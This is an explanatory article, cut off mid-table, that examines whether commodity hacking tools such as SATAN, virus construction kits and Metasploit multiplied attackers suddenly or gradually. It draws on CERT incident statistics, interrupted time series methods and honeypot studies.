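# Exploit kits, Metasploit and ransomware-as-a-service: did easier hacking tools multiply attackers suddenly or gradually?

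## What is a commodity hacking tool, and what would a step change in attackers look like?

A commodity hacking tool is an attack tool that many people can download, buy or rent, and use without being able to build it. Examples include free programs that search networks for weak points, packages of ready-made attack code, websites that knock a target offline for a few dollars, and extortion software that criminals rent out for a share of the proceeds. Since the 1990s, security specialists have responded to many such tools by warning that large numbers of unskilled attackers would follow, and some now give the same warning about AI models that anyone can download and run. These warnings are about the attacker population, the number of people who attempt attacks in a given period, which hardly anyone has counted directly. Most of the available figures are counts of attacks, reports or machines,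 which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the number of attackers.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, traced such flaws to bad design, mistakes in carrying out a good design, and careless set-up, such as a default password that nobody changed. Howard studied 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helped Internet sites deal with break-ins. Password problems were the most common weakness, recorded in 22% of those incidents.

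An exploit is code that takes advantage of one vulnerability. Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, for example by recording passwords or encrypting files. Attackers often use an exploit to get into a computer and then run malware on it. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a patch that fixes it, but the exploit still works on any computer whose owner has not installed the patch.

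The British paper *Common Cyber Attacks* (2015), by CESG and CERT-UK, two government security bodies of the time, divides attackers' capabilities into commodity and bespoke. Commodity tools are openly available and fairly simple to use. They include programs written for penetration testers, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, and remote-control programs such as Poison Ivy, which attackers had used for years. Bespoke tools are developed for a particular purpose and require specialist knowledge. Once defenders discover a bespoke technique in use, it usually becomes a commodity, sometimes within days.

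A novice here is someone who can run attack tools but could not write them, called a "script kiddie" in older sources. The use of a commodity tool does not show that an attacker is a novice, since *Common Cyber Attacks* also notes that attackers of every level tend to try commodity tools first because they are cheaper and are enough against badly maintained systems.

### The stages of an attack, and which of them a tool can take over

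In most attacks, the attacker finds a target, gets in, uses the access, and then makes money or causes harm. (*Common Cyber Attacks* divides the stages slightly differently, into survey, delivery, breach and "affect", which covers everything the attacker does once inside.) Different tools take over different stages. A scanner finds computers with known weaknesses. An exploit kit is a server package that gets the attacker in by testing a visitor's browser for known flaws and installing the customer's malware if it can exploit one. A remote-control program lets the attacker use that access. Ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply extortion software and infrastructure to the people who carry out the attacks, covers much of the last stage.

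A booter is a website that, for a small fee, takes a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Nobody has to break in, and the customer has almost nothing to do. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, found that customers typically paid $10 to $300 a month and ordered attacks through a simple web form, while the operator's servers did the technical work.

Few other tools cover every stage of an attack, which affects how many people a tool can let in. An attack takes roughly as much skill as the hardest stage the tool leaves to the attacker. If software does the breaking in but turning stolen bank passwords into cash still takes contacts and experience, the newcomers will be people who already have those contacts. SecurityWeek's *Attack Toolkits Dominating the Threat Landscape*, an account of a study by the antivirus company Symantec, gives some sign of this. It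 reports that by the time of the study, the people using attack kits included some whose expertise was in traditional crime such as money laundering.

### The threshold argument

The warnings are based on the idea that many people are willing to attack computers but few have the skill. A tool that lowers the skill required would therefore enable more of them to attack.

Coffee (1998), in *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, reported a talk in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that an exotic attack is difficult only for the first person who carries it out. Everyone afterwards can run that person's script, just as a teenager can fire a pistol without knowing any ballistics. A slide from *Intruder Trends*, presented at the 1997 Internet operators' conference APRICOT, lists "Transferring expertise to novices" among intruders' activities at the time. SecurityWeek's report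 on Symantec's study of attack kits quoted Stephen Trilling, a senior vice president at Symantec, as saying that kits made it "relatively easy for even a malicious novice to launch a cyberattack". Symantec expected the larger pool of criminals to produce more attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2024) similarly said in its annual review that the spread of advanced intrusion tools is lowering the barrier for states as well as criminals.

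Let *N* be the number of people willing to attack and *F(s)* the share of them whose skill is at least *s*, the level an attack requires. The number both willing and able to attack is then *N* × *F(s)*. If most of the willing have skill below *s*, a tool that lowers *s* can make that number many times larger on the day it appears.

That much is close to arithmetic, but the prediction of a flood also assumes that lack of skill was what held willing people back, that they will hear about the tool and try it, and that they will have some success with it. *N* × *F(s)* is an upper limit on the number of attackers, and the argument gives no reason to expect the actual number to reach it, let alone quickly.

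### Four quantities, and an illustrative example

It helps to separate the number of people able to attack, the number who do, the number of attempts they make, and the number of attempts that succeed. Risk analysts already do this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) base their estimates on the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. When they asked nine security experts how AI would change these factors in one scenario, the answers varied much more for the numbers of actors and attempts than for the probabilities. Some of that difference is expected, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a head count has no such limit. Even so, the number of attackers, which is what the warnings are about, is among the quantities on which informed people differ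 most.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose 100,000 people are willing to attack and 1,000 of them have the skill. Each of the 1,000 makes 10 attempts a month, and 20% of attempts succeed. Then a new tool enables 19,000 more people to attack. These newcomers are less persistent and much less competent, so each makes 2 attempts a month, and 1% of those succeed.

| | Before the tool | Once all 19,000 have started | Change |
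|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20-fold |
| Attempts per month | 10,000 | 48,000 | 4.8-fold |
| Successful attacks per month | 2,000 | 2,380 | up 19% |

All three rows describe the same event. A count of attackers would show a very large increase, but a victim survey might barely show a change, particularly if the 19% increase was spread over several years.

The result depends heavily on how skilled the newcomers are. With a success rate of a little over 5% instead of 1%, they would double the number of successful attacks. The result also depends on how much the tool helps people who were already skilled. If it let the original 1,000 make 12 attempts a month instead of 10, they would add 400 successes, slightly more than the 380 from all 19,000 newcomers. A rise in successful attacks after a tool's release is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that new people have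 arrived. The same ambiguity affects the arguments over SATAN, a free network scanner from 1995, and Metasploit, a free collection of ready-to-run exploits first released in 2003.

The number of people *able* to attack jumps on the day of release, but the number who *do* can rise more slowly. Suppose that 5% of the newcomers who have not yet started do so each month. Of the 19,000 newcomers, 950 begin in the first month and 19,000 × (1 − 0.95¹²), or about 8,730, have begun after a year. Half have started after some thirteen and a half months, and it takes nearly four years to reach 90%. Growth is still fast at the start, because the first 950 newcomers nearly double the original population of 1,000 attackers within a month. But successful attacks go up by only about 1% in that month, which is too little to distinguish from noise in any real data series.

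A constant 5% also makes growth fastest at the beginning. Tools more often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because people have to hear of a tool before they can try it. That slow start would make the rise in the first months even more gradual.

### Telling a step from a slope or a burst

Attacks can rise in several ways after a tool is released. In a step change, the number of attacks soon rises above what the earlier trend predicts and stays above it. In a change of growth rate, the number starts to climb faster, without a sudden jump. In a burst, the number rises and then returns to its earlier level or trend.

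Epidemiologists have a standard method for separating such patterns, the interrupted time series, which they use to judge the effect of a new law or vaccine. They take regular measurements from before and after the event, extend the earlier trend forward as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and compare it with what did happen. For a hacking tool released at time *T*, the model is

*Y(t) = a + bt + cD(t) + d(t − T)D(t) + error*

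where *Y(t)* is the quantity under study at time *t*, say the number of attackers in a given month, and *D(t)* is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *a* is the level at the start of the series. The trend before the release is *b*, the amount by which *Y* was already changing each month. The jump at the release is *c*: how far the new line begins above the point the old one had reached. The change in slope is *d*, the extra monthly growth on top of *b*. A pure step change has a positive *c* and a *d* of about zero, and a pure change of growth rate the reverse. The error term covers the month-to-month variation that the lines leave over.

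The *(t − T)* in the last term is easy to get wrong. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a widely available tutorial, originally multiplied *d* by *t* alone. That makes *c* the gap between the two lines at the start of the series, possibly years before the event, not the jump at the event. A *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) gave the corrected form.

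The worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. It uses 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events. Earlier research suggested that smoke's acute effects on the heart disappear soon after exposure ends, so the model includes an immediate change in level but no change in slope. Admissions were 11% below the level expected from the earlier trend.

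In the previous section's invented example, by contrast, nearly all of the first year's rise is slope. The number of attackers is flat at 1,000 before the release, so *b* is zero. Fitted to the first twelve months afterwards, the model gives a *c* of about 590 and a *d* of about 705 a month. Even the modest jump is an artefact of fitting a straight line to a curve. Much of what the security industry publishes comes in annual reports, and yearly figures would hide the difference between a jump and a slope. The average number of attackers would go from 1,000 in the year before the release to roughly 6,200 in the year after, which would look like a sudden leap on a chart with one bar per year.

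A burst needs a different term, one that switches on at the release and later switches off, or that decays over time. In the equation above, a burst tends to appear as a positive *c* followed by a negative *d*, and a few months of data are too few to show whether the decline will stop at the old level. Steady percentage growth can also mislead. If attacks were already growing by half every year, a straight line fitted to the earlier figures will run below the later ones whatever release date is chosen, so a tool that had no effect will seem to have sped up growth. The usual remedy is to fit the model to the logarithm of *Y*, so that *b* and *d* describe rates of growth and *c* describes a proportional jump.

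Lopez Bernal and colleagues add some conditions that hacking data often fail to meet. The event needs a clear date, which a sudden leak has but a tool that improves version by version does not. Researchers should decide on the expected shape before they look at the results, because someone who tries several shapes will eventually find one that fits by chance. Other events may also happen at the same time. For example, a popular exploit tends to come out just after news of a serious vulnerability, and the vulnerability would have attracted attackers anyway. Comparing the data with a series that the tool could not have affected, such as attacks on an unrelated kind of software, partly guards against this problem.

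### What the counts leave out

All of this assumes that somebody has measured *Y*, and nobody has measured it well for attackers. Howard found very little in the CERT records about who the intruders were or what they wanted, since the response team did not need to know. Incident reports will also tend to understate the share of novices, because victims and others have reasons to call almost every cybercrime sophisticated, including ordinary ones, as Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?*.

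The oldest difficulty in counting attacks is that most go unreported. In the mid-1990s one US Defense Department agency estimated from its own tests that about 1 attack in 140 led to a report, while an Air Force centre put the figure at 1 in 8. Howard showed that, as a result, estimates of all Internet attacks in 1995 ranged from 40,000 to 2.5 million. Howard also estimated that at least 96% of severe incidents reached CERT. Novices' attempts mostly fail, so they fall among the less severe incidents, where the record has the biggest gaps.

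Under-reporting at a constant rate would not hide a step change. If one attack in ten always came to light, every coefficient in the model would shrink by the same factor, and the step would still be visible. But a change in the reporting rate could be mistaken for a change in the number of attacks. In 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only 20% of the Hive ransomware group's victims had gone to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) cites an IBM finding that 40% of ransomware victims involved law enforcement in 2025, down from 53% the year before. If the number of victims stayed the same, a fall of that size would reduce the cases known to law enforcement by about a quarter.

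Surveys can include attacks that were never reported to the police, but they miss attacks that victims didn't notice. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, in which 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, covers only what organisations had noticed and were willing to mention. The reported rate can therefore rise because detection improves, or fall because businesses become less attentive, even if the amount of crime stays the same. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2023*, the share of businesses identifying a breach fell from the previous year's 39%, and smaller firms accounted for the drop. Over the same year, the share of the smallest businesses that called security a high priority fell from 80% to 68%. Criminals may have lost interest in small firms, but it seems at least as likely that those firms had stopped looking for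 breaches.

Cybercrime figures also need to be compared with the size of the Internet, which has itself grown. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, compares a town of 1,000 people and 100 violent crimes a year with a city of 100,000 people and 1,000 crimes. The city has ten times as many crimes, but each resident faces a tenth of the risk. Jardine compared various cybercrime figures for 2008 to 2014 with several measures of the Internet's size, and in all of the more than thirty comparisons the raw numbers gave a worse picture than the rates. Howard had found something similar for the early 1990s, when reported incidents rose by 41% to 62% in most years but still grew about 7% more slowly than the number of computers online. These rates are the right measure of the danger to a typical user, but they are less suited to showing how many attackers there are. The natural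 comparison for that is with the number of people online, because a growing Internet brings in willing attackers along with victims.

Counting machines is an even worse measure of attackers, because one person can control many machines. GreyNoise (2026), a company with sensors in more than 80 countries, recorded nearly 3 billion malicious sessions from 3.8 million addresses in the second half of 2025. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, grew from 2,000 addresses to 300,000 in 72 days. That growth would appear as a step change on a chart of attacking addresses, even if the number of people behind it had not changed. Booters distort the count in the opposite direction, since thousands of customers can attack from the same few rented servers.

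Leaked customer databases come closer to counting people, though their figures also need careful interpretation. The three booters that Karami and colleagues examined had 50,985 registered users, of whom 6,918 had paid for a subscription. The services had launched 637,381 attacks, about 92 for each paying subscriber. Lizard Stresser opened to wide publicity after its operators had disrupted the PlayStation and Xbox networks, and within weeks 12,935 people had signed up, of whom 176 paid. Karami and colleagues suspect that many of the others were just curious, though the site's insistence on Bitcoin probably deterred some customers too. Jair Santanna's method for analysing such leaks, which appears in Curated Intelligence's *Analyzing DDoS-as-a-Service customer databases* (2023), therefore separates users who opened an account, customers who paid anything and attackers who launched an attack.

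## Did the free hacking tools of the 1990s bring the predicted flood?

On 5 April 1995 the network security specialists Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a scanner that anyone could download from the Internet. Some commentators expected a wave of attacks to follow. Because the release has an exact date and CERT was already collecting incident reports, we can compare the prediction with what happened.

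### SATAN and the predictions of 1995

SATAN contacted computers over a network, noted which services each one offered, such as file sharing or e-mail, and applied simple rules to pick out likely weaknesses. The CERT Coordination Center (1995) examined a pre-release copy and listed about a dozen weaknesses that SATAN looked for, including shared directories open to any computer and old versions of the mail program sendmail. SATAN briefly described each problem it found and pointed to a remedy. It automated the search for vulnerable computers, but attackers still had to break in themselves.

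CERT's concern was therefore limited. A free, easy-to-use tool for finding old weaknesses increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them. CERT also expected that people might modify SATAN, perhaps adding code to break into the computers it found.

Others went much further. *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (Pessimists Archive, 2026), which likens the episode to the alarm over Anthropic's AI model Mythos, collects the quotations. Donn Parker, a computer security veteran, expected to see the Internet "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy" and compared the release to handing out rocket launchers at libraries and schools. Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest likened it to posting automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Joshua Quittner of *Time* was among the sceptics, predicting that SATAN would be another Michelangelo, a computer virus that had caused a scare out of proportion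 to its effects.

Farmer and Venema argued that administrators were neglecting known holes and would close more of them if they could find them easily. Farmer also thought that restricting the tool would not work, and the well-known intruder Kevin Mitnick had already stolen a copy. But Farmer said the release would cause "some serious damage to some people". The dispute with Parker was about how much damage it would cause and whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

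More than 10,000 people or sites downloaded SATAN within a few weeks, about four times the number of incidents reported to CERT in all of 1995. Lack of publicity was not going to limit its use. A month after the release, Parker conceded to the *Los Angeles Times* that the disaster had not yet come, but suggested it was only a matter of time.

The mockery had started within days on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. In a thread headed *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Christopher Klaus (1995) congratulated the Internet on surviving "hordes of hackers armed with SATAN". Klaus thought the tool too cumbersome for most intruders. It had crashed on a machine with 16 megabytes of memory, and it needed the programming language Perl, whereas most hackers could run only a "no brainer script". Wolfgang Ley (1995), of the German response team DFN-CERT, replied that proper Unix systems had more memory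 than that and that Perl was easy to install. Ley also pointed out that Klaus's message advertised a rival scanner, the Internet Security Scanner (ISS).

Ley and Klaus disagreed less about novices than it seemed. Ley answered the point about Perl by saying that Klaus must be thinking of would-be hackers, since people with real knowledge would have no trouble. If so, SATAN was free but still too hard for many of the people its critics feared most. Klaus added that experienced intruders had their own tools anyway. This made a flood from either group unlikely, but four or five days was too soon to tell. Klaus suggested a better test, asking CERT whether it had seen a dramatic increase in break-ins.

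### The flat years

CERT's annual counts are the longest series from the period. CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004), a repost of CERT's statistics page, gives the number of incidents reported and e-mail messages handled by CERT. The last column below shows the number of messages per incident.

| Year | Incidents reported | Change on year before | Messages per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
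| 1993 | 1,334 | +73% | 15.9 |
| 1994 | 2,340 | +75% | 12.6 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | +3% | 13.3 |
| 1996 | 2,573 | +7% | 12.2 |
| 1997 | 2,134 | −17% | 18.6 |
| 1998 | 3,734 | +75% | 11.2 |
| 1999 | 9,859 | +164% | 3.5 |
| 2000 | 21,756 | +121% | 2.6 |
| 2001 | 52,658 | +142% | 2.3 |
| 2002 | 82,094 | +56% | 2.5 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | +68% | 3.9 |

Reports to CERT grew by between 61% and 91% a year from 1990 to 1994, then almost stopped growing in the year SATAN was released. If they had kept growing at the 1994 rate, CERT would have received about 12,500 in 1997, nearly six times the actual number.

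Attacks may have grown more than these figures show. In notes to its 1995 statistics, the CERT Coordination Center gave three reasons for the slowdown. Many sites now reported to other response teams, some dealt with repeat incidents themselves, and CERT's staff had become better at recognising when several reports concerned the same intruder. Any of these would have lowered the count even if attacks were still multiplying. CERT added that its statistics did not capture how toolkits were becoming more sophisticated or how skilled intruders shared their expertise with novices.

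### A closer look at the records

Howard's 1997 dissertation on the CERT records, *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, helps to separate these possibilities. Until 1992 CERT had kept little more than an archive of e-mail, so Howard read more than 10,000 messages in order, searched for site names and other distinctive words, and sorted the messages into one file per incident. For later years Howard used summaries written by CERT's staff and merged those about the same incident. After removing 268 false alarms, Howard had 4,299 incidents. The merging made Howard's totals lower than CERT's, but they follow the same trend. Including false alarms, Howard counted 1,280 incidents in 1994 and 1,277 in 1995.

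The monthly figures, which are more useful than the annual ones, peaked at around 140 in early 1994 and fell to about 100 by the middle of 1995. Growth had therefore ended a year before SATAN came out, so its supporters cannot credit it with the slowdown. There was also no visible jump in the months after its release.

Break-ins that gave the intruder full control of a computer averaged around 30 a month in both 1994 and 1995. Underreporting is unlikely to explain why these serious cases did not rise, though it could more plausibly explain the lack of a rise in the failed attempts typical of novices. Howard found two peaks in failed attempts, in 1990–91 and early 1994, both before SATAN was released. He speculated that they might reflect "amateur" activity.

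All this makes a sudden flood in 1995 very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small jump. There were about 100 incidents a month, and the number varied so much from one month to the next that an extra ten or so would have been hard to see.

Howard's finding that incidents grew more slowly than the Internet depends on how the Internet's size is measured. Full-control break-ins grew about 19% more slowly than the number of hosts (the individual computers connected to the Internet) but about 36% faster than the number of domains (the named networks those computers belonged to). Howard attributed the difference to a fall in the number of hosts per domain. The comparison with hosts is also loose, because a straight-line trend accounted for only 16% of the variation in the rate.

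### How much did intruders use the free tools?

A toolkit of any kind appears in only 185 of Howard's 4,299 incident records, or 4.3%, and a scanner such as ISS or SATAN appears in 111. Scanners first appear in 1993.

These figures are minimums, and the true numbers may be much higher, because CERT's staff did not record tools systematically. The records of 448 incidents mention that intruders had cracked passwords, which requires a program, but only 52 mention a cracking program. If the staff left out scanners as often, the true number of incidents involving one would be about 950 rather than 111.

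There is also direct evidence that free scanners helped intruders. In September 1995 the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* described intruders who had scanned large ranges of addresses with ISS and then taken full control of many systems. Klaus had been advertising ISS on Bugtraq as an aid to administrators. CERT had already published an advisory about ISS in 1993, so the wave of scanning came about two years after the tool, which looks more like gradual spread than a sudden jump.

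SATAN may have played a part as well. In July 1995 the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a file-sharing system whose weaknesses SATAN checked for. But CERT did not mention SATAN and pointed instead to widespread programs that automated the attacks. The summary also reported a surge in IP spoofing, in which an intruder forges the address a message comes from, but SATAN did not do this.

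Richard Pethia, CERT's manager, thought easier tools were increasing the number of attackers. In June 1996 he told a US Senate subcommittee that even "technically naive" people could now scan the Internet for weaknesses, and that by sharing such tools intruders "increase their population and their impact". Pethia was well placed to judge, but his supporting figures were counts of incidents, not of attackers. Incidents had risen from 132 in 1989 to more than 2,400 in 1995, and nearly all of that growth came by 1994.

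The benefits that Farmer and Venema had promised were also slow to arrive. In late 1996, Farmer used SATAN to audit thousands of websites and still found unpatched vulnerabilities, according to Pessimists Archive. By then, administrators had been able to run the same checks for more than a year and a half.

### The climb after 1997

The number of reported incidents doubled every year on average from 1997 to 2003. If this was the predicted flood, it began about three years late and built up over several years. Scanners may still have contributed despite the delay, since tools could naturally take a few years to spread. The CERT Coordination Center's 2002 paper *Overview of Attack Trends* dates widespread scanning to 1997. But the increase has several other explanations, most of which require few new attackers.

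The Internet was growing very fast. Dividing each year's incidents by the number of hosts the following January gives about 4.8 per 10,000 hosts for 1994, 2.5 for 1995 and 3.6 for 2001. (The host counts come from Howard's dissertation and, for 2002, from Lipson's *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (2002).) Reports rose 22-fold between 1995 and 2001, but reports per host rose by only about 40% and were still below the 1994 level. The number of attackers may well have grown a great deal without easier tools, because more people were coming online.

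Automation also let each attacker do more. Before 2000, according to CERT's paper, a person had to start each new round of an attack. Worms, programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves, removed that limit. One worm, Code Red, infected more than 250,000 computers in nine hours on 19 July 2001. The CERT Coordination Center's *CERT/CC 2003 Annual Report* describes two of the most serious intruder activities of that year, both of them worms. A single author can cause thousands of victims to report an attack, so the number of incidents in these years is an even poorer guide than before to the number of people responsible.

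People also became more likely to report incidents. When the 2001 figures came out, CERT's Chad Dougherty attributed the increase mainly to greater awareness of what counts as an incident, according to Datamation's *Steep rise in net viruses software security flaws*. IT World Canada quoted him as saying that CERT still heard about only a portion of all incidents. Reports could therefore easily have risen faster than attacks.

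The ratio of messages to incidents suggests something similar. It was 11 or more throughout the mid-1990s, then fell to 3.5 in 1999, when incidents rose by 164% while the number of messages fell. Many of the new incidents may have been routine scans that needed only a short report, or staff may have been merging related reports less thoroughly. In either case, an incident in 2001 was probably smaller than one in 1995, and this accounts for part of the steepest growth in the series.

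From 2004, CERT no longer published the number of incidents because, it said, automated tools had made attacks so common that the count was of little use for judging their scope or impact. The warnings of 1995 were right to the extent that attacks on computers connected to the Internet had become constant within a decade. But CERT's explanation concerns automated attacks, and is not evidence that novices had arrived in large numbers.

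### Virus construction kits

Viruses hardly appear in the CERT records, perhaps because, as Howard suggests, a separate mailing list dealt with them. Yet some of the decade's easiest attack tools to use were virus construction kits. The Virus Creation Laboratory, from 1992, let users choose a virus's features from menus. PS-MPC, from the same year, generated the code from a list of settings. Neither required users to know how to program.

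The kits produced thousands of variants, but very few spread among ordinary users. Many of the viruses made with the Virus Creation Laboratory did not work. Viruses from the same kit also shared much of their code, so antivirus companies could often detect a whole family at once. Virus writers still had to get their viruses onto other people's machines, which in the early 1990s mostly meant using floppy disks and shared programs. The number of variants was also a very poor guide to the number of virus writers, because one person with a kit could make hundreds in an evening.

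E-mail made worms easy to distribute. On 11 February 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, released one disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. When someone opened the attachment on a computer with Microsoft Outlook, the worm sent copies of itself to everyone in their address book. De Wit, who said he did not know how to program, had made it with a free generator written by a young Argentine. The worm spread around the world within hours and faded within days as antivirus companies caught up.

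This is close to what the pessimists had feared, since one novice with a free tool caused a worldwide outbreak. The generator and Outlook together handled every stage from writing the worm to delivering it. But the outbreak was a burst caused by one attacker. Other people had the same generator, and only a few of the worms made with it, such as Homepage in May 2001, spread widely. Success also depended on a tempting disguise and a good deal of luck, which the generator could not supply.

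### The sophistication and knowledge chart

A chart from CERT popularized the idea that tools were steadily replacing skill. It is often associated with Howard Lipson, who worked there, and appears in his 2002 report on tracing attacks. Between 1980 and 2000, the line for attack sophistication rises while the line for intruder knowledge falls. Labels mark the techniques of each period, from password guessing at the start to distributed attack tools near the end. Lipson attributes the pattern to skilled attackers building toolkits that novices can use with the click of a mouse.

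The chart's vertical axis runs from "Low" to "High" without units. The report credits the chart to CERT and gives no data for either line. Howard's work provides some support for the rising line. In the 22 most severe incidents, intruders moved from simple commands and password cracking to programs that captured passwords from network traffic in 1993, toolkits in 1994 and forged addresses in 1995. The falling line is harder to support, because only 35 of Howard's 4,299 incidents contain any specific information about the attackers, and this consists of names, nicknames, locations or the fact that someone was a former employee. CERT could hardly have measured the average intruder's knowledge from records like these. The line is better understood as the judgement of people who had handled thousands of cases, which gives it some value.

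Even if both lines on the chart are accurate, they do not show how many attackers there were. Attackers' average knowledge can fall because novices join or because experts leave. The chart also does not support a sudden change, since it shows a gradual one over twenty years.

A second chart in Lipson's report is closer to a prediction about numbers. It tracks the incidents caused by a single vulnerability. Skilled intruders discover the flaw, novices begin to use crude tools, and automated tools bring the number of incidents to a peak. The number then falls as administrators install patches and intruders move on to other flaws. This chart has no units either, but it shows a burst of incidents for each vulnerability. A lasting rise would therefore need bigger bursts or more of them. The number of vulnerabilities reported to CERT did rise almost 16-fold, from 262 in 1998 to 4,129 in 2002, while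 incidents rose 22-fold.

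## Did Metasploit and published exploit code create new attackers or only faster ones?

If each vulnerability causes its own burst of incidents, as in Lipson's second chart, a tool can raise the total by making the bursts bigger or by causing more of them. Metasploit, the free collection of exploits that HD Moore released in October 2003, seemed likely to do both. It could break into weak computers rather than just find them, as SATAN did, and its developers kept adding exploits for newly discovered flaws.

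### What Metasploit changed

Moore worked for a small security firm whose penetration testers relied on exploits collected from the Internet. He explains in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that most of these were poor tools. Their developers seldom documented the limits of the flaw and often hard-coded details of one system, so an exploit could fail against a slightly different target. Testers also had to worry that a stranger's program might infect a customer's network.

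Metasploit separated the exploit from the payload, the code that runs once the attacker is in, for example to provide a command line. Moore said on the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that most earlier exploits had come with only one or two payloads. From version 2.0, released in April 2004, users could put the parts together "like Legos". That version had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, although not every payload worked with every exploit. Each new exploit worked with existing payloads, and someone who had learned to run one exploit could run the others in much the same way.

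Metasploit users still had to choose a target, work out which flaws it had and know what to do once inside. Two earlier products, Core Impact and Canvas, already offered something similar to customers who could afford them. The people who gained most from Metasploit were therefore those who had some skill but no money and no contacts among the people who traded exploits privately.

The collection grew through outside contributors. Moore and the other core developers often completely rewrote a newcomer's first two or three exploits but gave the newcomer the credit, which encouraged more contributions. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009 and kept it free. When Rapid7 (2012) celebrated the thousandth exploit in December 2012, outsiders had written more than half of the collection, and it was growing by about four exploits a week.

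This history makes a sudden increase in attackers in 2003 unlikely. Metasploit's first version had 11 exploits, and most people who noticed it thought it was a bad idea or badly made. It became powerful over several years, so there is no single date on which to look for a jump.

### HD Moore's Law

In 2011 the security analyst Josh Corman expressed the worry about Metasploit as a rule, "HD Moore's Law". *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013), a post for the research firm Securosis, gives the wording as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". Corman raised the idea in a conference talk in August and wrote it up three months later, according to Dark Reading's *Security Ostriches and Disintermediation*.

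The law predicts steady growth in what a casual attacker can do, not in the number of casual attackers. Analysts mostly used it to set a minimum standard for defenders. In TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* (2012), Mike Rothman of Securosis called Metasploit "the low bar" because anybody could download and use it, and said a company that could not stop a simple Metasploit attack was in trouble.

The law does not hold up well as a quantitative claim. Metasploit went from 19 exploits in April 2004 to 1,000 in December 2012, a 53-fold increase, or a doubling about every eighteen months. Casual attackers can hardly have become 53 times as powerful, because old exploits lose their value as people install patches, and an attacker needs only one that works on the target. The growth rate had also slowed by the end of 2012, since four exploits a week would add only about 20% a year to a collection of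 1,000.

The number of Metasploit users is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because it includes defenders. Moore said in Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit* that the user base grew five-fold in the year after the sale to Rapid7, while the number of exploits nearly doubled. He also said that Rapid7's backing had made companies much more willing to accept the software, so many of the new users were probably defenders. By 2012 more than a million different downloaders had used Metasploit's update server within a year, but nobody knows how many of them ever attacked anyone.

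### The dispute over publishing exploits

Moore published exploits mainly because defenders needed them to check whether their patches and security products worked. Moore also distrusted software makers, some of which had left reported flaws unfixed for more than a year, and told Rhysider that publishing a flaw was the fastest way to get it fixed.

Moore also argued that criminals often had the exploits already. Moore told TechTarget that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and similar programs had first turned up in real attacks. In an early case, someone who disliked Metasploit attacked a server belonging to Moore's employer with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in the file-sharing program Samba, and the server crashed. Moore recovered the exploit from recorded network traffic, told Samba's developers and published an improved version.

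People who traded exploits in private hated Metasploit because it gave everyone what they had kept to themselves. Their anger is some evidence that the tool widened access. Many security professionals disliked Metasploit too, and dismissed version 2.0 as a "script kiddie tool".

Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security accepted that an organisation could reduce its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit. But he argued that the tool raised overall risk, because attackers could use a new exploit long before most organisations had installed the patch. Marcus Ranum of Tenable had once agreed that Metasploit simply increased risk. By 2012 he thought that it also pushed system owners to strengthen their defences, and that nobody knew enough to say which effect was larger.

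David Litchfield defended Metasploit even though an exploit he demonstrated at a conference had been used to create the SQL Slammer worm. The worm, whose code was largely based on his, hit 75,000 systems in 2003, although a patch was available. One person could have released it, in which case the published exploit led to 75,000 victims but at most one new attacker.

### Four years of honeypot records

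Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tried to measure how much novices were using Metasploit. They had almost four years of records from Leurré.com, a network of honeypots, which are decoy computers that record whoever contacts them. The network had about 50 sites in 30 countries, each imitating three computers.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier looked for traces of Metasploit in network traffic, because traffic does not show whether the sender is a novice. In a laboratory, they ran the exploits from Metasploit 2.7 with every available payload against a copy of a honeypot site, which produced about 4,000 recordings. They reduced each recording to a signature made up of the network services the attack contacted, the number of decoys it hit and the number of packets it sent to each.

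They then searched the Leurré.com database, which sorted past traffic into about 150,000 clusters, or groups of addresses that behaved almost identically towards a site and so were probably running the same program. About 19,000 clusters matched a Metasploit signature, far too many to be credible. Some exploits matched thousands of clusters each, probably because unrelated programs contacted the same services in the same way.

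Ramirez-Silva and Dacier used the release dates of versions 2.0 to 2.7 and their exploits to remove the false matches. They applied three filters in turn, each to the clusters left over from the previous ones.

| Filter | Clusters kept | When their combined activity peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest day ever was within 5 days of the exploit's first release | about 700 | 1 day after release |
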